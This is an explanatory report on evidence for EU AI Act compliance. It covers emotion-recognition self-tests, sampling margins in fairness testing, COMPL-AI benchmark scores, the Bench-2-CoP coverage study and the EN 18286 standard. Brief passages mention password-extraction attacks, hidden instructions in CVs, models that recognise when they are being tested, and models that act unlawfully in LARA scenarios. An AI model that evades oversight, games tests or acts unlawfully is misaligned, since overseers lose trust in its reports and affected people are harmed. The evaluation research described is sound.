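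| Robustness to attacks | Red teaming | Test | No |
| Fallback | Handing control to a person after a failure | Control | No |
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Calibration, or whether confidence matches accuracy | Test | Partly, since both figures appear but without a comparison |

An attacker could use patterned glasses to make such a model classify every face as angry. Nobody tried such an attack on EmoTorch. Some of the missing checks would be excessive for an art installation, where a frozen film would do little harm. A provider of emotion recognition for border police could not justify omitting them on those grounds.

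Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as complete or compulsory, and it has gaps. It sets no pass marks, so a provider cannot tell from it how closely a model's confidence has to match its accuracy to pass the calibration check. Calibration is also the only check listed under accuracy. A model that gave all four emotions a score of 25% and was right a quarter of the time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for recognising emotions. The provider would also have to measure accuracy directly, preferably for each group of people separately.

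All seven of the list's checks for human oversight under Article 14 are controls. One confirms that an operator can take over from the system at any time, but none measures how often operators do so when the system is wrong.

### How a real gap can go unseen

When a provider measures accuracy for each group, the estimates are less precise for small groups. Suppose a provider tests a system on 1,900 images of people from the majority and 100 images of people from a minority. The system is right 90% of the time for both groups, and the provider reports that it treats them equally.

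Another 2,000 images would have given slightly different results. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a margin of error. If a system has a measured accuracy of *p* on *n* independent images, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the majority, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,900), or about 1.35 percentage points, so the system's true accuracy for this group is probably between 88.6% and 91.4%. For the minority, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or about 5.9 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 84% to 96%.

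The provider's claim of equal treatment is therefore weak. If the true accuracy for the minority were 85%, the system would make 15 errors per 100 images of the minority, compared with 10 per 100 of the majority. A test with 100 minority images would still show an accuracy of 90% or more about one time in ten. Overall accuracy would fall only from 90% to 89.75%, so it would hardly reveal the problem either.

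The provider can fix this by testing more people from the minority. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images, and matching the majority's margin would take 1,900 images of the minority. If the minority made up 5% of the population and the provider collected images at random, it would need 38,000 images to get that many. It would need far fewer if it deliberately sought out people from the minority.

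Autischer and colleagues do not report how many test images they had for each group, which makes their fairness figures hard to interpret. If the 62% for African-American faces came from 100 images, the margin of error would be about 9.5 points, more than the 7.85-point gap between racial groups. With 1,000 images, it would be about 3 points. The poor result for older people is more reliable. An accuracy of 45.61% requires at least 57 images, with 26 correct answers. Even with only 57, the margin of error would be about 13 points, which still leaves this group below the 60% minimum.

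These margins account only for random sampling error. They assume that the images are independent, but ten altered copies of one photograph add much less information than ten new faces. They also assume that the group labels are right, but FairFace estimated them from photographs. Wrong labels tend to make differences between groups look smaller. If a tenth of the images in each of two groups belonged to the other group, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8 points.

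### Sensitive data for bias tests

A provider could get more reliable labels by asking people about their ethnicity, which is one of the protected "special categories" of personal data in EU law. To rely on the exception in Article 4a, for finding and correcting bias, the provider must meet the usual data protection rules and six further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
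- The provider limits the reuse of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
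- The provider's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Article 10 of the original Act had a similar rule, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union moved it to Article 4a in 2026 and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data under the same conditions if a bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but the article does not require them to look for such bias. The exception already applies, so that providers of high-risk systems can test for bias before their main duties begin.

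The sampling example suggests how a provider could justify using such data. It could decide how large a gap it wants to detect, show by calculation that 100 images are too few, and collect the number required. A vague wish for better data would probably not count as strict necessity. Age and gender are not special categories, so a provider doesn't need Article 4a to find out why its system fails older people, though the ordinary data protection rules still apply.

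Two of the conditions complicate testing. A provider that deletes the data after correcting a bias cannot repeat the test when it later updates the model. The ban on access by other parties could also prevent a small firm from giving the data to an outside laboratory, though it is unclear whether a contractor who works on the provider's instructions counts as another party.

### Internal control step by step

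Test results like these are one ingredient of internal control, the provider's own conformity assessment under Annex VI. Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), explains it in more detail in a guide for companies, which is not legally binding. The provider has to take three steps:

1. Check the quality management system. The provider confirms that it covers all 13 elements in Article 17.
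2. Examine the technical documentation. The provider gathers the file, checks that it covers Articles 8 to 15, and assesses whether the system meets each of them. For some requirements it is enough to read documents, while others call for trials or tests of the system. The provider records how it checked each one.
3. Compare the file with what happens in practice. Qualified employees who know the system verify that its design, its development and the plans for monitoring it after sale match the documentation.

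According to AESIA, the provider has then passed the conformity assessment, presumably as long as the checks found no problems. It must document the whole procedure and show the record to the market surveillance authority on request.

The work on EmoTorch would fit into the second step. Its figures on accuracy and altered images are evidence for Article 15, and its analysis of who appears in the data is evidence for Article 10. The study contributes little to the rest of that step, such as risk management, logs and human oversight. It contributes nothing to the first step, because the three researchers don't have a company's quality management system. The third step can't be carried out either, because there is no monitoring plan to compare with the technical documentation. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge most of this, listing quality management, technical documentation, post-market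 monitoring and the formal conformity assessment as remaining work.

### Whether the self-assessment could count today

A maker of hiring software could complete the missing parts and use internal control, but a maker of emotion recognition software could not at present, however good its tests were. Emotion recognition falls under point 1 of Annex III, on biometrics, where internal control is open only to providers that have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the rule, describes these standards as those for demonstrating that a system meets Articles 8 to 15.

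No such standard exists as of December 2026. The only harmonised standard under the Act so far is EN 18286, which Digital Policy Alert records as applicable since 14 October 2026. It covers quality management under Article 17, so even following it completely does not show that a system meets Articles 8 to 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite that is still in development. For instance, iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the standard on logging was still a draft in July. The Fraunhofer catalogue cannot replace the missing standard, because it is not a harmonised standard and the Commission has not adopted it as a common specification.

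A provider of emotion recognition software would therefore need a notified body for a valid conformity assessment today. That body would also need to be designated for emotion recognition, which the European Union lists as a separate category of systems that notified bodies can apply to assess.

The provider has until December 2027. In the meantime, a self-assessment like that of EmoTorch can serve as preparation, and a provider could include the test results in the technical documentation that a notified body will examine. If harmonised standards for Articles 8 to 15 appear in time and the provider applies them in full, it may use internal control instead. People disagree about whether providers of biometric systems should be allowed to judge their own work.

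The Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in education, and no assessment can make the banned uses legal. An employer may not use a model like EmoTorch to check whether staff look calm in meetings, and a school may not use it to look for fear during exams, even if the model is highly accurate and works equally well for everyone.

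## Benchmark suites for language models: COMPL-AI

COMPL-AI is a free collection of benchmarks for large language models, arranged around the AI Act. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss start-up LatticeFlow AI released it in October 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises with a rule for scoring the answers. EmoTorch has one task, so its developers could test it on labelled photographs, but companies use large language models for thousands of tasks, and developers usually test them with benchmarks. COMPL-AI's scores are useful for comparing models on some of the Act's requirements, but they can't show that a model complies with the Act.

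### From the Act to a score

The Act's recitals contain a list of ethical principles for AI. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, took six of these principles, such as transparency, and collected the provisions of the Act that belong to each. From these they derived 18 technical requirements, and they then looked for benchmarks to measure them. The chain for one requirement runs as follows:

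1. Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI.
2. The researchers turned this into a technical requirement, "disclosure of AI presence", under which a model must deny being human.
3. They generated 74 scenarios with yes/no questions on this point, some straightforward and some deliberately misleading.
4. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model denies being human, from 0 to 1.

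Claude 3 Opus, by the American company Anthropic, scored 1.00. Yi-34B, a Chinese model, scored 0.36, or about 27 correct answers out of 74, which is below the 0.50 expected from tossing a coin.

The score is not an exact measure of compliance with Article 50(1), because the article applies to the finished system and COMPL-AI tests only the model inside it. A shop could build a chatbot on Yi-34B and meet the duty by placing a clear notice above the chat window. A telephone assistant built on Claude 3 Opus could break the rule if it disclosed that it was a machine only when callers asked. The test is still worth running, since a chatbot that says it is human contradicts the notice.

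Guldimann and colleagues tested twelve models and obtained scores for 11 of the 18 requirements.

| Technical requirement | Example of a test | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and predictability | Exam questions with typos or dialect words | 0.53 to 0.90 |
| Resilience to cyberattacks | Tricking the model into revealing a password | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| No copyright infringement | Completing passages from copyrighted books | 0.98 to 1.00 |
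| Privacy | Completing a named person's email address | 1.00 for all |
| Capabilities, performance and limitations | Exam questions and programming exercises | 0.48 to 0.91 |
| Interpretability | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Disclosure of AI presence | Asking the model whether it is human | 0.36 to 1.00 |
| Traceability | Detecting a watermark in the model's text | 0.00 for all |
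| Absence of bias | Ambiguous questions that invite stereotyped answers | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Fairness | Comparing recommendations for different groups of people | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Harmful content | Prompts that invite toxic text | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The researchers found no adequate test for explainability or for corrigibility, meaning how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results. They could not examine training data because they had no access to it. The remaining four requirements are forms or summaries. The principle of human oversight has no technical requirement because the researchers judged that it concerns the whole system and its use.

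### What the 2024 results showed

Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scoring highest. Small models were usually less robust than large ones. Models that did well in one area did not always do well in others. For example, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B was among the better open models at exam questions and programming but had the lowest scores for interpretability and fairness. All twelve models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to the models that companies use today.

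Guldimann and colleagues also concluded that none of the models fully complied with the Act. Their main reason was that the developers had published too little about training and training data, which is unrelated to the benchmark scores. They also counted the absence of watermarks as a failure to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2). That was premature in 2024, when the duty did not yet apply, and a company might add the marking outside the model, where COMPL-AI would not find it.

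### What an average hides

A model that scores 0.95 for robustness, 0.90 for bias and 0.20 for disclosure has an average of about 0.68, the same as a model that scores 0.70, 0.68 and 0.67. But the first model claims to be human in four out of five conversations, which may well put its provider in breach of Article 50 unless something else in the system informs users. The provider can't make up for that with good results on bias, because each legal duty applies separately.

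The real results contain similar cases. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.84 is the average of its scores for five principles:

(0.83 + 1.00 + 0.71 + 0.68 + 0.98) / 5 = 0.84

The transparency score of 0.71 is the average of the scores for four requirements: 0.89 for capabilities, 0.98 for interpretability, 0.97 for disclosure and 0.00 for traceability. Without traceability, the transparency score would have been 0.95 and the overall score 0.89, so a complete failure on one requirement lowered the overall score by only 0.05.

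COMPL-AI's fairness score combines only two tests. The first checks whether a model's guesses about people's income depend on their sex, and the second checks whether it gives the same recommendations to people with different protected characteristics. Mistral-7B scored 1.00 on the first test and 0.02 on the second, but its fairness score of 0.51 doesn't show this difference.

The researchers used simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. However, averaging by principle gives the requirements unequal weight. Harmful content is the only scored requirement under its principle, so it counts for a fifth of the overall score, while disclosure counts for a twentieth. When the researchers instead gave all 11 requirements equal weight, Yi-34B's overall score fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

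Averages are also easier for the press to report than tables. Insurance Journal's *EU AI Act Checker Reveals Big Tech’s Compliance Pitfalls* (2024) reported that models by Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged 0.75 or above on the public leaderboard, but also mentioned shortcomings in key areas. The Alibaba and Mistral models tested in the COMPL-AI paper averaged between 0.72 and 0.74, so the leaderboard may have calculated averages differently.

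EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, a ranking from early 2026 based on preliminary data, gives GPT-5.5 an overall score of 76 out of 100 and a grade of B, based on component scores of 59, 100 and 68. The ranking is titled "Safe AI Certificate", but it is not a certificate under the Act.

### No pass mark

Even a single, unaveraged score does not settle whether a model complies, because the Act sets no pass mark. Nobody has decided whether a chatbot may claim to be human in one conversation out of 100, or how many attacks out of 1,000 a model must withstand. Guldimann and colleagues accept that they cannot turn their scores into verdicts on compliance until there are standards for doing so, and they state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software. LatticeFlow AI's marketing is less cautious. *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance* promotes COMPL-AI as the first framework to "evaluate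 GenAI compliance" with the Act.

The difference has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An overall score of 0.84 would be of little help to a provider that had to answer for a particular duty.

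### The current version and its users

The developers have since rebuilt COMPL-AI on Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's software for running such tests. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*, the project's GitHub page, still described the update as in progress in March 2026. According to the page, old and new scores are not comparable, even for the same benchmark, because the scoring has changed. For instance, some multiple-choice tests now score the model's written answer instead of the probability it assigns to each option.

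The COMPL-AI page advertises 23 benchmarks but lists 27. Nine of them measure capabilities, and newer ones cover honesty and factual accuracy. The list has no tests for privacy, copyright or watermarks. The lack of a watermark test is unfortunate because the duty to mark AI-generated content now applies to older systems too.

There seem to be no published results for the rebuilt suite. The latest results from the original one appear to date from February 2025, when LatticeFlow AI tested two small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The DeepSeek models ranked lowest on the leaderboard for cybersecurity and showed significantly more bias than the models they came from, but did better at avoiding toxic text. Running the same tests before and after a change is more informative than an overall score because it shows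 which properties got worse. A company that adapts somebody else's model could use COMPL-AI in this way.

Anyone with some programming experience can run the suite. MLOps Community demonstrates the process on Google's Gemma-2-9B. The user runs the tests, uploads a results file and receives a report arranged by principle and requirement. It is unclear how many companies do this for compliance. EU officials welcomed COMPL-AI when it came out, and the OECD lists it in an international catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but no authority appears to use it for supervision.

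### How much common benchmarks cover

COMPL-AI depends mostly on benchmarks that other researchers designed for other purposes. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such benchmarks cover the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that can contribute to systemic risk.

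The researchers reviewed the documents of five large developers to see which benchmarks they used. They chose five common benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions written by experts. Together the six contain 194,955 questions. Human experts, and then three language models, labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and tendencies that each one tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, so the researchers used it to label all the questions.

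Each share in the table is an average across the six benchmarks, which prevents the largest one from dominating. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can test several things.

| Capability or tendency | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (presenting false information as fact) | 104,640 | 61.62% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.19% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.20% |
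| Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 | 12.35% |
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 7.86% |
| Long-term planning | 851 | 3.04% |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 | 0.93% |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 | 0.78% |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 | 0.23% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.16% |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | 0.15% |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 | 0.14% |
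| Learning new tasks | 169 | 0.13% |
| Seeking power or resisting control | 15 | 0.10% |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | under 0.01% |
| Autonomy | 5 | under 0.01% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

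The five zeros are the most convincing part of the study, because all six benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, which are a poor way to test whether a model would hide its actions from the people supervising it. Prandi and colleagues add that their method probably overstates coverage, because it credits benchmarks for indirect connections.

Some of the larger question counts are less reliable. Nearly all the questions on harmful use come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the labelling model put 1,852 of 2,500 questions in that category. It seems unlikely that three quarters of an academic exam would test whether a model tends to do harm. Most of the questions on images and other media only describe a picture in words. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination.

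The choice of benchmarks also makes the gap look wider than it is. The researchers' review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's tests for biological risks, but the study excluded them. It also excluded programming benchmarks, which may give some indication of a model's ability to do AI research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised evaluations, which are often confidential. They therefore conclude only that the public benchmarks developers cite most often are not enough to meet the Code.

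### Leaked questions and easy tests

A benchmark can also be unreliable on the subjects it does cover. One cause is leakage, where test questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a benchmark's questions without memorising any answers, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. Its expected score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, and the score alone doesn't show that memorisation added eight points.

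The developers of COMPL-AI give leakage as one reason for replacing benchmarks in the current version. The replacements will eventually have the same problem. One of them is the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its questions were new to models trained in 2024, but a company training a model in 2026 may have collected them from the web with the answers. Keeping the questions secret would be safer, but outsiders could not then inspect or repeat the test.

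A benchmark also loses its value when every model does well. In the 2024 results, all twelve models scored 1.00 for privacy and at least 0.98 for copyright. The privacy test used names and email addresses from a public collection of text, because the researchers did not know what personal data each developer had used. A model could pass simply because its developer had trained it on different personal data. In EuroSafeAI's 2026 ranking, the top five models all score 100 on the same part of the evaluation, so that part does not distinguish between them.

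Such tests also raise average scores. Every model scored at least 0.96 on two of COMPL-AI's five principles, privacy and social well-being. Together, these two principles added about 0.39 to each model's overall score.

### Tests that measure something else

COMPL-AI counts exam and programming results towards transparency because Articles 13 and 53 require providers to document what a system or model can do. But these articles require an accurate description, so a weak model with accurate documentation satisfies them better than a strong model with none, even though COMPL-AI gives the strong model the higher score. Prandi and colleagues cite research that found a similar problem in safety benchmarks, where high scores often reflect a model's general ability.

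A model can also know a rule without following it. GPT-5.5 did very well on Virgolin and colleagues' questions about the AI Act. SecurityBrief UK reports that LARA, a 2026 test, put models in ten scenarios based on the Act and EU data protection law, covering matters such as unlawful manipulation and misuse of personal data. GPT-5.5 acted lawfully in only about 38% of cases, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, in about 54%. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and LARA has only ten scenarios. Still, a provider would be wrong to cite GPT-5.5's results on the AI Act questions as evidence that it behaves lawfully.

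Scenario tests have their own difficulties, among them that some models recognise when they are being tested.

### When an imperfect measure helps

The developers of COMPL-AI do not deny most of these weaknesses. In their launch statement, INSAIT and its partners said that copyright and privacy remained difficult to benchmark. They present the suite as a first step. Martin Vechev of INSAIT, quoted in The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations*, invited other groups to improve the mapping and add benchmarks. The developers argue that an open measure that anyone can repeat and criticise is better than none, particularly while official standards are missing.

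This argument is good where a requirement concerns behaviour visible in a model's output and people broadly agree on the right answer. Disclosure is the clearest example. Resistance to attacks and robustness to misspelt questions also qualify, although a provider needs fresh attacks as well as published ones. The bias tests cover only certain groups and situations, so they can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. A repeatable suite also fits the Article 53 duty to document evaluation results and the part of Article 55 that calls for standardised methods.

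The argument is much weaker for privacy and copyright, where a test that every model passes may only give false reassurance. It does not apply to human oversight or explainability, which COMPL-AI does not measure. Providers need other evidence for the risks at the bottom of the table from *Bench-2-CoP*. Prandi and colleagues recommend combining benchmarks with red teaming and monitoring after release.

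A provider of a high-risk system, such as hiring software built on a language model, could use COMPL-AI to choose between two models or to check whether an update has made its model easier to attack. The provider would still have to test the finished software on job applications, because none of the 27 benchmarks measures how often the software rejects suitable candidates.

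## The first harmonised standard: EN 18286 on quality management

The EU has an official standard for how an AI provider organises its work, but none yet for how accurate or fair an AI system must be. If a provider follows the standard, EN 18286:2026, its quality management system is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act. That presumption does not cover the AI system itself, so a provider could follow the standard fully and still sell hiring software that breaks the Act.

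### How the standard came about

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, wrote the standard. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Britain and Türkiye. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI. They assigned the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021.

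According to the European Parliament, the committee missed its first deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August, which the committee also missed. The delays can't have surprised the Commission, because about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main problems were the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

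The Commission could have written its own specifications instead. It said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, though it might publish guidance to fill the gaps.

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft, and then a formal vote by the national members. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the AI standards. A draft that wins the vote at the end of the enquiry can now be published without the formal vote, and a small group of experts took over drafting the most delayed standards. This saves months, but national members lose a chance to object, and fewer people do the drafting.

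The draft of EN 18286 went out for enquiry in the same month. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard has had legal effect under the Act since 14 October 2026, about 18 months after the original deadline. A small firm with no written procedures may need most of the time until December 2027 to implement it.

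### What a provider has to do

In the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), "quality" means compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A recruiter might call hiring software high-quality because it is fast and finds good candidates, but neither speed nor finding good candidates would count as quality in this sense unless the Act required it.

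The requirements are in seven groups, numbered 4 to 10. The table uses the draft's headings, some of which changed in the final version. The examples illustrate what a company that sells CV-screening software might do.

| Clause | Subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Identifying the legal requirements, a strategy for meeting them, documents | A list of the duties that apply to CV screening, with the person responsible for each |
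| 5. Management responsibility | Quality policy, roles and authority | A named manager who can stop a release |
| 6. Planning | Risks to the management system itself, quality objectives | A plan for when the only employee who can run the bias tests leaves |
| 7. Support | Resources, competence, communication | Training in statistics for the testers |
| 8. Product realisation | Risks, life-cycle stages, design, verification and validation, data, environmental sustainability, product documentation | A rule that each version must pass tests on job applications before release |
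| 9. Operation and control | Deployment, suppliers, changes, post-market monitoring, serious incidents, failures to meet requirements | A new round of tests when the supplier of the underlying language model updates it |
| 10. Performance evaluation | Review, improvement, planning of changes | A yearly check of whether staff follow the procedures |

Most of these subjects come from Article 17. Clause 9 may be the most demanding for a small firm that builds on another company's language model, because the firm can control its own releases but may not know what its supplier has changed or when.

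The standard covers two kinds of risk in separate clauses, and a company could handle one well and neglect the other. Clause 6 covers the risk that the procedures fail, for instance because nobody has time for them. Clause 8 covers risks from the product, including harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

EN 18286 covers some technical subjects fairly briefly. The draft has less than a page on data management, compared with about two on post-market monitoring, probably because a separate standard will deal with data. Until that standard appears, a provider that follows EN 18286 must have a procedure for managing data but gets little help in deciding whether the data are "sufficiently representative" under Article 10.

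CEN-CENELEC allows a provider to adapt its quality management system to the size of the company, as long as the system still gives the level of protection that the law requires. A company with five employees, for example, doesn't need a quality department. A maker of medical devices can add the new requirements to the quality system it already runs under ISO 13485, the usual standard in that industry, instead of running a separate one.

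The draft also has an annex on consulting people whose fundamental rights the system may affect. In our example, these would be job applicants or groups that represent them. The annex is "informative", which in a standard means that it offers guidance and contains no requirements of its own.

### How the presumption of conformity works

A standard does not gain legal effect simply because experts have agreed on it. For EN 18286, the process has the following steps:

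1. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Companies may follow it, but doing so creates no presumption yet.
2. The Commission checks whether the standard reflects the Act and meets the terms of the request. Its checklist asks, among other things, whether the text is clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices and whether others could repeat the tests it describes.
3. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.
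4. A provider applies the standard and keeps records that show this.
5. An authority that inspects the provider starts from the position that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The authority can still find a breach, but it has to show one.

The Commission can also end the presumption. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object if it thinks a standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

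In practice, a provider that follows EN 18286 has less to justify. Suppose an inspector asks a company why its procedure for reporting serious incidents is adequate. If the company followed the standard, it can show that its procedure matches the relevant clause. The Act also allows a company to design its own procedure, which may be better, but the company then has to argue from the general words of Article 17 that the procedure is adequate.

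Under one criterion in the Commission's checklist, a standard should set requirements for the design and properties of a product rather than for a company's competence or resources. But the draft of EN 18286 has clauses called "Competence" and "Resources", because Article 17 regulates the company. No standard on quality management could meet the criterion literally, so the Commission's officials presumably made an exception.

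### How far the presumption reaches

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. The European Commission repeated this limit in its 2025 request to the standards bodies, and Annex ZA of EN 18286 lists the parts of the Act that the standard aims to cover. CEN-CENELEC names Article 17 in particular.

The provider of the hiring program that wrongly rejected 30% of suitable women and 10% of suitable men could follow every clause of EN 18286. It would still have to use its own tests to show that the program's data meets Article 10 and its accuracy meets Article 15.

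Under internal control, the provider assesses its own conformity. EN 18286 helps mainly with the first step, verifying the quality management system. The provider must still examine the technical documentation and check that it matches the system's design and the monitoring plans. The standard may make this easier, since good quality management should mean that test reports are on file.

As adopted in 2024, Article 40 of the Act applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, and the Commission's request likewise mentions Articles 9 to 15. Article 17, on quality management, is outside that range because it sets a duty for the provider, not a requirement for the system. Still, the Commission requested a standard on quality management and has now cited it under the Act, so it clearly intends the presumption to apply, and an authority is unlikely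 to disagree.

### The standards still to come

The Commission has also requested standards on the subjects below. All were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The last column gives examples of questions a maker of hiring software would like the standards to answer.

| Subject | Article of the Act | A question for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | When is the remaining risk to applicants acceptable? |
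| Data quality and bias | 10 | How many people from each group should the test data include? |
| Logging | 12 | Which events must the software record? |
| Transparency | 13 | Which error rates belong in the instructions? |
| Human oversight | 14 | How can a provider show that recruiters are able to overrule a score? |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Which measures of accuracy are suitable? |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Must the software resist hidden instructions in a CV? |
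| Conformity assessment | 43 | How should a provider check and record its own compliance? |

The standards may not cover all of these questions. They have to work for exam scoring and border control as well as hiring, so they are unlikely to set a maximum rate of wrongful rejection. They could instead require each provider to choose a limit, justify it and test against it. That would improve on the present situation, because an inspector could at least check whether the justification was sound, but the company selling the software would still choose the limit.

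Providers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow either, and the Commission has not yet requested one.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not do the same job

Many companies already have, or are considering, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems published in December 2023. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out how the bodies that issue these certificates must carry out audits and what their auditors must know.

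| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | Providers of AI systems | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Main aim | Compliance with the AI Act | Responsible management of AI in line with the organisation's objectives | Competent and consistent audits |
| Presumption under the AI Act | Yes, for quality management | No | No |

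The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve for Article 17. It found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems.

ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Suppose biased hiring software wrongly rejects 200 suitable applicants a year. If one in 100 of them sues and wins €10,000, the company can expect to pay €20,000 a year. If removing the bias costs €50,000 a year, a company that considers only its own finances will leave the software as it is. Under the Act, the harm to the 200 applicants counts even if none of them finds out why they were rejected.

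This example slightly overstates the difference between the two standards, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society. An organisation that does this assessment carefully may reach the same decision as one that follows EN 18286. But the Act requires a provider to manage the risks to other people whatever its business objectives are, and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee that the provider has done so.

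The certificate is still useful. The draft of EN 18286 includes a table that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, and another for ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management. A certified company can use the relevant table to find which of its procedures it can keep and which it has to extend. A vendor's claim that the certificate makes the company "AI Act compliant" deserves scepticism.

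### What good procedures prove about a system

A certificate for an organisation's procedures, whether under ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286, is weak evidence that any particular system is accurate or fair. For example, two companies that sell hiring software might set different limits for wrongful rejections, one at 5% and the other at 25%. If both test each version against their limit, keep the results and require a manager's signature before release, an auditor who checks only whether the procedures exist and staff follow them would pass both. A stricter auditor might ask the second company to justify its limit, but would need an idea of what is acceptable, which a standard on procedures does not supply.

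A test can also be poor even when the provider carries it out exactly as written. A provider could perfectly document a test that used only 100 images of people from a minority, and an auditor who didn't know enough statistics to ask about the sample size would miss the problem.

Auditors usually look at a sample of records, so they can also miss failures to follow the procedures. Suppose a company has released 200 updates and skipped the bias test for ten of them. An auditor who picks ten updates at random has about a 59% chance of missing all ten that skipped the test. If the auditor picks 50, the chance falls to about 5%, but the audit takes much longer.

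Procedures are still worth checking, because test results are hard to rely on without them, and even a good test doesn't show a buyer whether the company will test the next version. An accuracy figure is useful only if somebody can find out which version of the software was tested, which data the testers used, and whether the software has changed since. A good quality management system records these details. It also gives somebody the authority to stop a release and makes it more likely that a complaint from a rejected applicant reaches an engineer who can investigate it.

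The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write EN 18286, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard gives consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. That may prove right in the long run, since careful companies probably make fewer mistakes, but the effect is indirect and nobody can measure it yet.

A provider can follow EN 18286 without a certificate. Certification firms may offer audits against the standard, and a cautious buyer might ask for one, but a certificate adds nothing to the legal presumption.

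### The dispute over fundamental rights

Standards that touch on fundamental rights involve choices that measurement and technical expertise cannot settle. If a hiring program cannot have both equal error rates and equal selection rates for men and women, engineers can calculate the consequences of each choice, but somebody must still decide which matters more.

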